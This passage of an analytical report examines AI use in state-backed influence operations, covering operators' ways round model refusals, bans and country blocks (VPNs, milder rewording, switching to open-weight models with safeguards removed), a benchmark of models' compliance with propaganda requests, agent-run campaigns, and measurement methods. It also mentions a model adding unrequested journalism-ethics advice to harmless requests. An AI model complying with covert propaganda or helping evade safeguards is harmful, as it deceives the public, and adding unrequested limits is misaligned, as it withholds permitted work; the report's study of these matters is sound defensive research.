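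This is good evidence that a single deceptive fake rarely requires AI, but weaker evidence about operations that need many fakes. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write at least 1,500 descriptions of images. Even at $100 each, making those images by hand would have cost $150,000, probably far more than one person could afford. The collection also included only cases that journalists had noticed, so it can't show how much operators gained from less visible uses such as translation.

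In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued more generally that people who want false stories can already find more than they have time to read, so additional stories may not increase how many they consume. They also argued that better quality would matter little because crude fakes already satisfy that demand, and that personalised messages would still have to reach their targets and might not persuade them. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written after the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay still thought that the early warnings had been exaggerated.

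The later experiments support their doubts about personalisation, because personalisation added very little. But an argument about how many false articles people want to read doesn't cover conversations, which persuaded people more than static text did, or propaganda that people encounter without seeking it out. In the Twitter study, most exposure to the Russian accounts came from other users' reposts, not from following those accounts.

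Recent elections don't settle the dispute. In 2024 Brookings found little evidence that foreign operations using AI had meaningfully affected elections. It considered three possible reasons: the threat was overhyped, societies had become better prepared, or operators had become better at hiding. Only the first would support the explanation that propaganda has too little effect to be worth improving.

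Iran's AI-generated Lego videos are also a counterexample. Max Lesser, an analyst of influence operations, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that they were probably among Iran's most successful propaganda aimed at foreign audiences. His assessment is an expert's impression, not a measurement of how the videos affected viewers. A studio could have made similar animations without AI, but more slowly and at greater cost.

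### Whether AI could find the audience too

The evidence so far mostly concerns AI that writes messages for people to distribute. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that groups of cooperating AI agents are a different kind of threat. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues describe the mechanism in more detail in *IO Factory* (2026). Earlier bots were repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators were expensive. Agents could keep stable identities for long periods, write in different voices and adapt to the responses they get. Readers would see what looked like many unconnected people arriving at the same view.

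If this works, it would weaken all three claims in the effectiveness explanation. Someone who ignores one stranger's post may be more willing to accept what seems to be the majority view in their own community. Agents could also gain readers by joining conversations that real people are already having. Hired workers could hardly maintain thousands of convincing identities at a comparable cost, so no cheap older method could replace the agents.

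The argument still depends on real people seeing the agents' posts. New accounts start with few followers, and if a thousand agents mainly reply to one another, nobody else sees the consensus they appear to form. Platforms can also make it harder to open accounts, or remove accounts that act together. Schroeder and colleagues themselves say that the ultimate impact of swarms is not predetermined.

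Olejnik and colleagues tested their model of such a campaign on a simulated social network with up to 100,000 agents. They ran each simulation with and without operators, and measured how far the simulated public moved towards the operators' goal. A post could have an effect only after a simulated user had encountered it. They warn that the results don't estimate persuasion in the real world, because their own rules determine how much a post can change a simulated person's views. The simulation can therefore help compare assumptions about a campaign, but it can't establish that a swarm would work. The agent-run campaigns reported from Iran and China in 2026 were too crude to settle the question.

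Influence operations may also reach an audience through chatbots. When tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the fake Talarico video, people could encounter the story without seeing any of the operators' accounts. Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that chatbots can give an influence operation more credibility than any social media post could. This would help an operator with the part of the work that appears to matter most under the formula.

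### Why weak effects don't explain low use

Even if this evidence showed that propaganda barely works, it would explain only why AI-assisted campaigns have had little impact, not why operators didn't use AI. Many of them ran campaigns with small audiences long before they had language models. DFRLab's *Iranian election interference* (2024) describes a group of Iranian accounts with about two million followers that a platform removed in January 2019. Iranian operations continued after that, even though later networks had much smaller audiences and Meta had found by 2022 that they were trying to reach fewer people.

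An organisation that has already decided to run a campaign needs a different reason to reject AI. Let B be the value of any extra influence that AI brings, S the money it saves and F the cost of adopting it. The organisation gains from using AI whenever

B + S > F.

If propaganda has no effect, B is zero, but S may still be large. In the earlier invented example, the savings cover the model's cost after about 4,100 posts, even if none of them persuades anyone. An operator in that position has good reason to make its content more cheaply but little reason to improve it.

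Using AI for drafting and planning can save propagandists staff time whether or not any foreign reader changes their mind. This fits the recent record better than the idea that weak effects keep operators away from AI. According to Axios, Meta now finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, although state-backed campaigns have typically had low reach. DiResta's October 2026 analysis describes Iranian propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

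Operators also act on the effects they believe propaganda has, or can persuade their funders it has, rather than the effects researchers measure. A survey that found no change in opinion would give a firm like the Social Design Agency, which reported exposure as success, little reason to abandon propaganda, with or without AI.

Weak effects could still deter people who haven't yet started an operation. In the invented example, 1,000 handwritten posts cost $4,670 and persuade two people, or $2,335 per person. Using a model lowers that to about $1,720 per person, still far more than the estimated $100 to persuade a voter by traditional methods. A political party that wanted votes would do better to spend the money on ordinary campaigning. Cheaper text might therefore attract few newcomers, even if existing operators adopt it.

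Scammers provide an indirect test because they know how much money each message brings in, while propagandists have a harder time measuring their returns. Brookings observed in 2024 that AI-generated content was more common in spam and scams than in politics. This fits the idea that people adopt AI where they can see results. It also fits the skill-and-cost explanation, since scammers keep the profits.

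The strongest evidence would come from parties or firms that considered running a covert AI campaign but decided against it because they expected it to have too little effect. Such decisions seldom leave a public record, and investigators looking for active operations are unlikely to find them.

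## Testing whether safeguards keep operators away

An operator who would save money with AI still has to get access to a model. According to the safeguards explanation, refusals, account bans, country blocks and the risk of exposure have kept many operators from using AI. Providers have refused requests and closed accounts, but it is less clear whether those operators then gave up on AI or found it elsewhere.

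### What each safeguard would have to do

| Safeguard | What happens | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines a request | Cover most of what operators need, including tasks that look like ordinary work |
| Account ban | The provider closes the operator's accounts | Come before the operator has finished the work, and keep them from opening new accounts |
| Country block | The provider offers no service in places such as China and Iran | Keep out people who can use a VPN, which hides a user's location |
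| Exposure | The provider publishes what the operator did | Worry operators enough that they never send a request |

The explanation also requires that operators have no good substitute. If a user whom one company bans carries on with another company's model, the ban has moved the use of AI without preventing it. Suppose a provider blocks a share b of the operations that use its models, and a share m of those continue with AI from somewhere else. The real fall in use is then

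b(1 − m).

If 100 operations use a provider's models and the provider blocks 60 of them, it will record a 60% fall in operations using its models. But if 45 of the 60 switch to other models, only 15 have stopped using AI. Switching may still take time or leave an operation with a worse model, so a safeguard can be useful without reducing the number of operations that use AI.

Exposure is the hardest of the four to assess because providers have records of refusals and bans, but not of operators who never open an account for fear of being exposed.

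### Refused requests

In the refusal that attracted the most attention, ChatGPT would not help a police-linked user plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The user returned about two weeks later and asked it to polish a status report. OpenAI found that the report covered five of the six themes in the original request, omitting only conditions in Inner Mongolia. In the report, the operators claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for support.

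Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) accurately reports the refusal in its headline, but the campaign went ahead anyway. The refusal probably didn't cause the campaign's failure either, since the user already had the main ideas and platforms quickly removed many of the accounts. At most, ChatGPT withheld advice that might have made the campaign less clumsy. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back with the status report, so it might not have learned the outcome if it had closed the account straight after the refusal.

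The Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri relied on a model much more heavily for its Malaysian election platform. According to Anthropic, the company sold access to the platform, which it passed off as a defence against disinformation. But in its own documents, it advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations.

The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, concentrating on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive divisions. It managed the thousand or so fake X accounts and helped them avoid detection. It also supplied a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, for which Claude rewrote genuine Malaysian reporting under invented bylines. The site also republished stories from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source. The operators produced fake intelligence dossiers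 accusing an opposition politician and civil-society groups of wrongdoing, though Claude found no evidence when it looked for support for allegations against named people.

Claude refused some requests in full or in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability. The refusals may have changed some documents, but by the time Anthropic banned the account, the platform already covered every step from choosing which voters to target to posting content aimed at them.

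Some of the work, such as analysing census data, would look harmless by itself. That can't fully explain why the refusals had so little effect, because Claude also helped with software for running fake accounts and evading detection, which is hard to mistake for ordinary business. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the operation. The ban ended access to the model used to rewrite the news, but Anthropic could not close the accounts on X or delete software that the company behind the operation already had.

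Anthropic saw no sign that real communities had picked up the operation's content. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but those figures came from the operator's own tools. Anthropic also found no evidence that the operator got the contract it pursued with Malaysia's communications regulator.

A refusal can reduce harm even when an operation continues. The Russian-speaking user who supplied Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user turned to stories based on anonymous sources. The operation still counts as one that used AI, but the refusal may have spared those people from arrest or worse.

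### How often models comply

These cases came to light because providers chose to report them, so they can't show how often models refuse. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. From these it extracts claims that would be harmful if many people believed them, leaving out any that an automated fact-check rates as true.

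The researchers then ask each model to write social media content supporting a claim. They word the request in four ways, meant to represent operators with different levels of sophistication. None mentions propaganda or where the claim came from. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it more harmful. Another model grades the answers, and it agreed with human graders 92.3% of the time.

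As a comparison, the researchers also gave the models 50 harmless political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics.

| Developer | Models tested | Complied with state-backed claims | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | 9.0–13.2% | 70–72% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Luna, Terra | 44.5–53.6% | 95–97% |
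| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, V4 Flash | 61.7–66.6% | 96% |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Gemma 4 31B | 63.8–78.3% | 97–100% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 91% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 99% |
| Mistral | Ministral 3B, 8B, 14B | 87.9–90.7% | 95–97% |

Differences between developers were much larger than those between big and small models from the same developer. Models also differed in what they did when they didn't fully comply. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post almost every time, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. The Ministral models made the claim worse in more than 60% of their answers, for example by inventing details.

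A model can have a low compliance rate for reasons other than safeguards against propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not fully comply with 30% of the harmless claims, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless claims but only 18% of a set of factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Quelle and colleagues attribute this gap to political censorship. Such censorship would hinder a critic of Beijing more than a Chinese propagandist.

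If an operator can use any of the 17 models, the most permissive one matters more to the safeguards explanation than the average one. That model, Ministral 14B, failed to deliver the full claim only 9.3% of the time. Anyone can download several of the permissive models, including the Ministral family, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4, and run them without an account that a provider could close. The compliant models may write less persuasive posts than the cautious ones, but the benchmark doesn't measure persuasiveness.

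Safeguards also do not necessarily get stricter over time. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of the state-backed requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

The figures come from requests in English to models as they were in July 2026. Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages, where safety training is often weaker. They also tested single requests, whereas a provider decides whether to ban someone by looking at a pattern of behaviour. The provider may therefore use requests that its model complied with as evidence for closing an account later.

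### Getting back in after a block or a ban

Country blocks haven't kept out determined users. The Chinese teams that campaigned about data centres and tariffs reached ChatGPT through VPNs, according to OpenAI, and the Iranian propaganda institutions reached Claude the same way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the Russians promoting the Burke Institute also used VPNs. But threat reports can't show how many people gave up when they found the service unavailable, because those people never became users.

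Bans have also failed to end some operations. In October 2025 OpenAI described a small network, probably from China, that it named "Nine—emdash Line". The network posted about the president of the Philippines, Hong Kong's pro-democracy activists and Vietnam's conduct in the South China Sea. After OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts, some of its X accounts kept operating, and the Philippine news site Philstar.com discovered them independently. People could have written those accounts' posts, so the case is evidence that the operation survived, but not that it still used AI.

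Other operators kept using AI. The actor behind A2Z was found using Claude, and the operators of Stop News returned to ChatGPT. The Stop News operators had ChatGPT write video prompts that seemed intended for a different model, so a ban by one provider could have interrupted only part of their work. Anthropic also expected the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts to try again, and built detection around the operation's typical behaviour, which should at least make a return harder.

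Stop News also provides the best evidence that safeguards can reduce use. VIGINUM, the French agency, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published reports about it. OpenAI noticed the same change in what the operators requested when they returned. If they had switched to another image generator, VIGINUM should still have found AI images in what they published. But during 2025 the operators were posting videos with an AI newsreader. They may have used fewer images because they feared another report, because they had lost access to a convenient tool, or because they now preferred video.

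### Whether exposure deters operators

An operator who is banned loses an account, and may lose the whole operation if a report about it is published. Olejnik argued in 2025 that covert operations can't reliably depend on another company's servers, because the company might discover them, cut them off or reveal their aims. Olejnik considered this a reasonable explanation for why no confirmed state actor had yet run a significant operation that way. OpenAI had by then disrupted several smaller operations linked to China and Iran, so the argument depended on what counts as significant.

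Operators do risk exposure. OpenAI learned of the Dark Clark operators' campaigns from their internal reports. Yet many operators accept this risk, including the Iranian users who named their employers to Claude and the user linked to Chinese police who had ChatGPT edit descriptions of work done on other models.

OpenAI called it ironic that the two Chinese campaigns about American technology had used an American model, and said it couldn't determine why. The operators could have used capable Chinese open-weight models, which would have kept OpenAI from seeing their work. They may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, or may not have minded being reported on. A contractor could even welcome a report if it tells its funders that exposure proves its impact, as the Social Design Agency did.

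More careful operators may have stayed away, and providers' records would not include them. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but these operators could still use AI tools other than ChatGPT.

### What small models can do

Operators can instead run a small model on their own computers. In an experiment, Olejnik had four such models write as political characters ranging from far left to far right, each with a particular tone and way of arguing. The models replied to 180 real discussions from a Reddit forum where people debate one another's opinions.

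The models consistently stayed in character. The character description affected the replies more than the choice of model did, so an operator who lost access to one model could replace it fairly easily for this task. When the models had to answer someone else's argument, they stuck more firmly to their assigned ideology and produced extreme content more often.

The model that graded the replies was a version of one of the four, so it might have favoured writing like its own. The study also didn't measure whether the replies would persuade anyone or pass as human, and an operator would still need accounts and readers. It supports the narrower conclusion that keeping a fake person's politics and tone steady doesn't require a provider's best model. Olejnik therefore recommends that defenders put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns. That steadiness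 might help defenders spot fake people, since real people's views and moods vary more from one conversation to the next.

### Where use should have grown

If safeguards were the main restraint, operators should have adopted AI as open-weight models improved, and most of that growth should have happened where providers could not see it. Use of monitored models should have stayed low, because those models still had safeguards.

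Some evidence points to the hidden growth. The clearest case is the network behind DCWeekly and CopyCop, which apparently moved from OpenAI's GPT-3 to versions of Llama 3 on its own machines. The Chinese police units, by their own account, used Chinese open-weight models, as did the agent-run campaigns reported in 2026. We don't know that safeguards caused the choice in any of these cases. Running a model on one's own machines can also be cheaper for large jobs, and a Chinese police office has other reasons to prefer Chinese software.

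The prediction that operators would avoid monitored models has held up less well, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reported more and more operations among their own customers. Better detection could explain some of this increase, but not why ministries, police officers and hired firms were still using ChatGPT and Claude when they could download capable models for free.

Safeguards therefore seem to affect which models operators use, and for which tasks, more than whether they use AI. Safeguards may have mattered more before good open-weight models existed, although even then DCWeekly's operators got what they needed from a monitored model. They could still stop people who lack the skill to run a model themselves, but that group will shrink as the software gets easier to use.

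A future fall in provider-reported cases would be difficult to interpret. Suppose a provider reports 20 operations one year and 10 the next. Ten operators may have given up on AI, or they may have moved to models they run on their own machines. The provider may also have investigated less, or published less of what it found.

To tell whether banned operations use less AI or find another way to access it, researchers could compare their output before and after the ban with that of similar operations that kept their access. If the banned operations published less, worked in fewer languages or went back to copying articles, the ban probably reduced their use of AI. If they continued at the same rate and their posts still contained telltale AI errors, they had probably found a replacement. Providers could make this comparison possible by publishing the date of each ban and the accounts and websites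 involved.

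## Telling a rise in use from a rise in reporting

A rise in reported cases is as hard to interpret as a fall. The number of cases observers report is, on average, the number of operations using AI multiplied by the chance of catching each one. Suppose observers report 10 operations one year and 20 the next. If their chance of catching an operation rose from 20% to 40%, about 50 operations used AI in both years. If it rose from 20% to 50%, use fell from about 50 operations to about 40, even though reports doubled.

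An analyst can infer more use from more reports only with evidence that the chance of detection stayed about the same. That chance almost certainly changed between 2024 and 2026, because model providers began publishing what they could see. Several other changes can also raise the number of reports.

### What else raises the count

Elections attract operators and investigators at the same time. Google closed 123 YouTube channels in April 2026 that were linked to Argentina and Chile and were taking sides in Colombia's presidential election, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). An increase around an election may be real but temporary. An analyst can allow for this by comparing years with similar elections, or the same country at two successive elections.

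The count also rises when another company starts reporting the operations it disrupts. TikTok disrupted more than 50 influence operations in 2024 and reports its disruptions every month (TikTok, 2025). NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found that TikTok was the only major platform to publish detailed information on such operations during the centre's study. If X did the same, dozens of new cases might appear within a year even if operators changed nothing.

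Long-running series can change their scope. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory's network of fact-checkers, is the first issue of a redesigned monthly report. The previous 60 editions covered the EU and Norway, while the new series adds more countries, so a jump in its totals after July 2026 might come only from those countries.

Looser definitions have a similar effect. Meta's August 2026 report on an Iranian network aimed at Americans mentions that some of the network's content was AI-generated. OECD's *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026), an entry in a public tracker of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that goes further, describing AI as managing the fake accounts and directly causing harm to communities. A database built on descriptions like this will contain more serious AI incidents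 than one built on Meta's own wording.

Publicity can distort a figure or make one case look like several. The EU recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them, but the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU’s Information Space* (2026) reported that all 540 involved AI. The *New York Times* published its investigation of agent-run campaigns on September 18, 2026. Other outlets summarised it the next day, including The Express Tribune in *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), and a trade site ran the story on October 4 as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Someone counting news articles would count this one investigation several times, in both September and October.

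Operators can also change the number of operations counted, for example by splitting one into several. Meta found that the people behind Doppelganger, which had been a single high-volume operation, had added a series of smaller and tactically distinct campaigns. According to Social Media Today, Meta's totals since 2017 were 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China in late 2024. By August 2026 they were 53, 41 and 14. The combined rate rose from roughly 11 networks a year before late 2024 to about 16 a year afterward, and some of that rise may come from the same people running more campaigns.

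### Which evidence deserves more weight

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single cases | Someone has used AI in a particular way | Investigators publish striking cases more readily than typical ones |
| Counts of reports | Observers know of at least this many operations | Elections, new reporters, looser definitions, publicity |
| AI share among operations found by methods that ignore AI | Whether AI has become more common among operations that get caught | Investigators may have become better at recognising AI |
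| Repeated random samples of posts | Whether the AI-made share of content has changed | Classifier errors; very few posts come from influence operations |
| Leaked operator records | What an operator used, including for work that never appears in public | The records cover one organisation, which may exaggerate |

The share of detected operations that use AI is more informative than the number, because extra searching raises the number but should leave the share about the same. If a platform doubles its investigators, it should catch about twice as many operations that use AI and twice as many that don't. This works only if the investigators look for something unrelated to AI, such as suspicious logins or payments. A model provider's records can't supply the share because they cover only people who use its AI.

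Analysts can study random samples of posts without first catching an operation, but the samples have to be very large. If one post in 10,000 comes from an influence operation, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 10 such posts. An analyst could sample more heavily from political discussions in a country with an upcoming election, as long as the sampling rule stays the same from year to year.

Leaked records, such as invoices for model access or an archive of requests, are the strongest evidence because analysts don't have to guess what a model wrote. But one leak describes only one organisation, so to show a general rise, an analyst would need records from several operators, covering an earlier and a later period.

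### A worked comparison

Suppose a platform catches 60 operations in each of two years through suspicious logins, then checks each one for AI. It finds AI in 6 operations the first year and 18 the next, so the share rises from 10% to 30%. The 95% interval for the difference between two shares is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of operations. Here the square root is about 0.071, so the rise is 20 points, give or take 14, and the interval runs from about 6 to 34. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large a difference, though the real rise could be much smaller than 20 points.

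The calculation assumes that the 60 operations are independent. If 20 firms ran three operations each, and each firm used AI in either all three or none, the platform would have only 20 independent observations a year. The interval would then run from −4 to 44, and the analyst couldn't rule out that nothing had changed.

The interval also doesn't account for any change in the platform's ability to recognise AI. If 18 of the 60 operations used AI in each year, but investigators noticed only a third of them the first year and all of them the second, they would report the same rise, from 6 to 18. The best protection is to keep the first year's posts, so that the same people can check both years' operations with the same methods, without knowing which year each came from.

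### The European Union's incident reports

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes an annual report on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference. The report counts incidents, meaning deceptive actions with a particular aim, so one operation can account for many. Of the 540 incidents from 2025 that EEAS (2026) examined, 147 (27%) involved AI, up from 41 a year earlier.

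This series is more useful than most because it has a denominator. If the 2024 total was similar, the AI share rose by about 20 points, with an interval of roughly 15 to 24, so chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Better detection might explain it, since EEAS opened a new monitoring hub and expanded its monitoring and early warning during 2025. But to account for the whole rise, its analysts would have to have been only 28% as likely to recognise AI when it was used in 2024 as in 2025. That is a large change for one year, especially as AI content was becoming harder to recognise, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

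It is less clear what increased, because a few prolific operations could account for much of the increase. The report names two Russian operations, Storm-1516 and Overload, as users of AI-generated video and cloned voices, and each can produce many incidents. If both switched to AI in the same year, the share of incidents involving AI would jump even if no other operator changed its methods. An analyst with the underlying data could check this by counting each operation once instead of counting every incident.

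Whether some cases count as AI use also depends on how strictly analysts classify them. Paperwall, a network of fake news sites that launders Chinese state content, added 108 web domains and 15 languages. It republished translated articles within hours, which suggests automation, but EEAS had no clear evidence that it used a language model to translate them. The operators of another Chinese network left error messages and prompts on their websites. A strict rule would count only the second network as using AI, while a loose one would count both.

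EEAS warns that its sample is selective and doesn't claim that it is representative. It doesn't monitor every region or language, and about 88% of the content it recorded came from X, partly because data from X is easier to get. Two annual totals also aren't enough to distinguish exponential growth from a single jump, although the foreword, by the EU's foreign policy chief Kaja Kallas, calls the growth in AI use exponential.

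The series is also poor evidence of greater reach. EEAS found that much of the AI material was low quality and that engagement from real users remained low. Its figures support little more than the claim that more of the incidents it monitors involve AI.

### NewsGuard's count of AI-made news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, has counted AI-made news sites since 2023. Its first count was 49 sites in seven languages (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*). Later counts were 150 (MediaPost, *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*) and 966 (The Decoder, *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*). By March 2026 the total was 3,006 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*).

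NewsGuard has changed both how it defines AI-generated sites and how it finds them. At first a site had to be "mostly or entirely" produced by AI. Now there must be clear evidence that AI produced a "substantial portion" of it, so a site with many human-written articles could qualify. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* describes the early searches, which looked for phrases that chatbots commonly produce and then used a text classifier to check the results. In March 2026, NewsGuard launched an automated system with Pangram Labs, whose detector can flag sites that never published such a phrase (NewsGuard, 2026).

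The published growth rates suggest that the new detection system has affected the count. The Decoder reported that the total had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to about 3,000 means adding about 1,500 sites in a year, or 125 a month, so the current rate is roughly two to four times the average for the preceding year. Site owners may be creating sites faster, but a better detector finding sites that already existed would produce the same pattern.

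Many of these sites exist to earn advertising money, so most of the list may have nothing to do with influence operations. The list would also miss an influence operation that edits its AI articles carefully, because a site doesn't qualify if people exercise significant oversight of its content. And NewsGuard doesn't divide its total by the number of all news sites. The series is good evidence that AI-made news sites are numerous and easy to make, but it can't show how much faster propagandists are adopting AI.

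### Series from the platforms

Meta's threat reports come closest to showing what share of influence operations use AI when the operations are found by methods that don't look for it. In May 2024, Sato's *Meta says it removed six influence campaigns* reported that only some of the networks in Meta's quarterly report had used AI. A year later, SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks* described three more networks and mentioned AI-generated personas in the Chinese one. In March 2026, Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* still gave a Pakistani network a separate case study because it used AI widely. Five months later, Meta found that every network it described had used generative AI.

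That August report describes 12 networks, and Meta identified all but one through its own investigations of behaviour and technical traces. The exception was the Burke Institute, which OpenAI had found through the operators' use of ChatGPT. AI appeared in all 11 of the others. If those 11 were a random sample of the operations on Meta's platforms, we could be 95% confident that more than about 76% of those operations used AI. Meta chose which networks to describe, so the sample wasn't random, but it would be hard for selection alone to produce such a high share.

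The size of the increase is less certain than the 2026 level. Meta's earlier reports may have mentioned AI only where it seemed notable, so operators of other networks may have used it too. Meta also counts any use it can identify, from a single profile photo to an automated system that writes and posts comments. Because the share has already reached 100%, Meta would have to track later growth by reporting how much of each network's output AI produced, or how many stages of the work used it.

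A platform's enforcement totals can be misleading. One entry in Google's *TAG Bulletin* for the last quarter of 2025 records that Google closed 3,715 YouTube channels linked to China. The equivalent entry in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives 2,254. The 39% fall could mean that the operators opened fewer channels, that Google blocked more of them at registration, or that it had already cleared a backlog. Neither figure measures how much AI the channels used.

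TikTok reports that in the second half of 2025 it proactively removed more than 98% of the videos that broke its integrity and authenticity rules. That percentage can cover only videos that TikTok identified at some point, so an AI-made video that nobody recognised as part of an operation would be missing from both the removals and the total.

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, applied one method to three years of posts on X. It trained models to find accounts that share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material while misrepresenting who runs them or posting automatically. In 2024, 2025 and 2026 it found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase. The number of posts from these accounts halved. Among the pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number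 of languages used rose from two to six.

This is the best public evidence against the idea that AI has already flooded X with propaganda accounts. The changes fit operators using AI for pictures and translation, but the company inferred much of that use. Operators could have made similar changes with stock photos and an older translation program.

Keeping the method constant doesn't guarantee a constant chance of detection, either. On average, the company's models found 83% of the accounts they were meant to find, and were right about 86% of the accounts they flagged. Over the same three years, the accounts began to post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones paused each day as if asleep. If these changes had cut the share that the models found from 83% to 60%, the count could have stayed steady while the real number rose by 38%. The study also leaves out accounts that never mention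 Russia, Ukraine or China and accounts made to spread a single story, so it would mostly miss an agent that opens disposable accounts.

### When an explanation stops holding

Each of the four explanations for low observed use implies evidence an analyst could look for. The percentages and periods here are judgment calls, but setting them now would make an unwelcome result harder to dismiss later.

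| Explanation | Observation that would show it is ceasing to hold | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Internal records from operations caught for other reasons show that investigators had already recognised at least 80% of those using AI | Hardly tested, since few such records are public |
| Skill and cost | Operators with fewer than ten staff use agents as often as large ones, and clumsy errors disappear from most of their output | Weakening: individuals and small firms have automated their work, but much of the content is still crude |
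| Effectiveness | In repeated studies outside the laboratory, AI-made posts win more real readers or change more minds than hand-made posts from similar accounts | No such result |
| Safeguards | Most banned operations return to their earlier volume with another model within three months | Weakening: some operators run open-weight models with the safeguards removed |

These changes could happen separately, and they would affect reports differently. If the detection explanation stopped holding because investigators could suddenly see almost all malicious use, reports would surge while use stayed the same. If the skill-and-cost explanation stopped holding, use should rise first among small operators, many of whom might run models that no provider can monitor. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic could then stay flat even as use rose.

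Existing operators can save money with AI even when their propaganda doesn't work. Evidence that AI posts had begun to persuade people would therefore mainly influence parties and firms that have so far stayed out of covert propaganda, by giving them a reason to start.

### Thresholds for use, autonomy, reach and effect

"AI propaganda is rising" can mean that more operators use AI, that people do less of the work, that more people see the results, or that more people act on them. Each meaning needs its own threshold for what counts as a rise.

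| Rise in | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Use | The AI share among operations caught by their behaviour rises by at least 10 points in a year, with a 95% interval wholly above zero and no change of reporter or counting rule |
| Autonomy | Three unrelated operators each run a campaign for a month in which agents obtain accounts, post and reply while people make fewer than one decision in ten; logs or two independent investigations confirm it |
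| Reach | The share of operations in which an item that AI helped to make reaches Breakout Category 4 or higher rises by at least 10 points, with a 95% interval wholly above zero and one team doing the rating |
| Effect | Two independent studies with a comparison group find that an AI-assisted campaign moved opinion or behaviour in its target audience by at least one percentage point |

The threshold for reach uses a share of operations because the highest score tends to rise as the list of operations grows. If the share rose from 10% to 20%, an analyst would need about 100 operations in each year for the confidence interval around the increase to exclude zero. OpenAI's 30 cases are far too few, so companies would have to pool their findings and agree on how to rate them.

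A threshold of one point is also hard to meet. The study of Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 had almost 1,500 participants, and its 90% interval for support for Trump was nearly two points wide. A campaign could decide a close election with an effect that such a study would miss. Failing to meet the threshold would therefore mean that nobody had demonstrated a one-point effect, and a smaller effect would still be possible.

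Analysts who choose different numbers should publish them before the data arrive, because at least one of the dozens of available measures will usually have risen. It is too late to do this for 2026, so that year can only serve as a baseline for testing 2027.

### The agent campaigns of 2026

The *New York Times* investigation is the main evidence of greater autonomy. Frenkel and colleagues reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel used freely downloadable Chinese models to build hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts about politics and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse. US officials said it was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models handled every stage of a campaign. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian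 campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials, and the details that outsiders can check are less dramatic. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, the Iranian agents' accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. In August, Meta had described what is almost certainly the same network, with 4 Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Meta called only some of the content AI-generated and didn't mention agents in that case. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or chose not to publish, but the public evidence shows only 35 accounts, which a few people could manage by hand.

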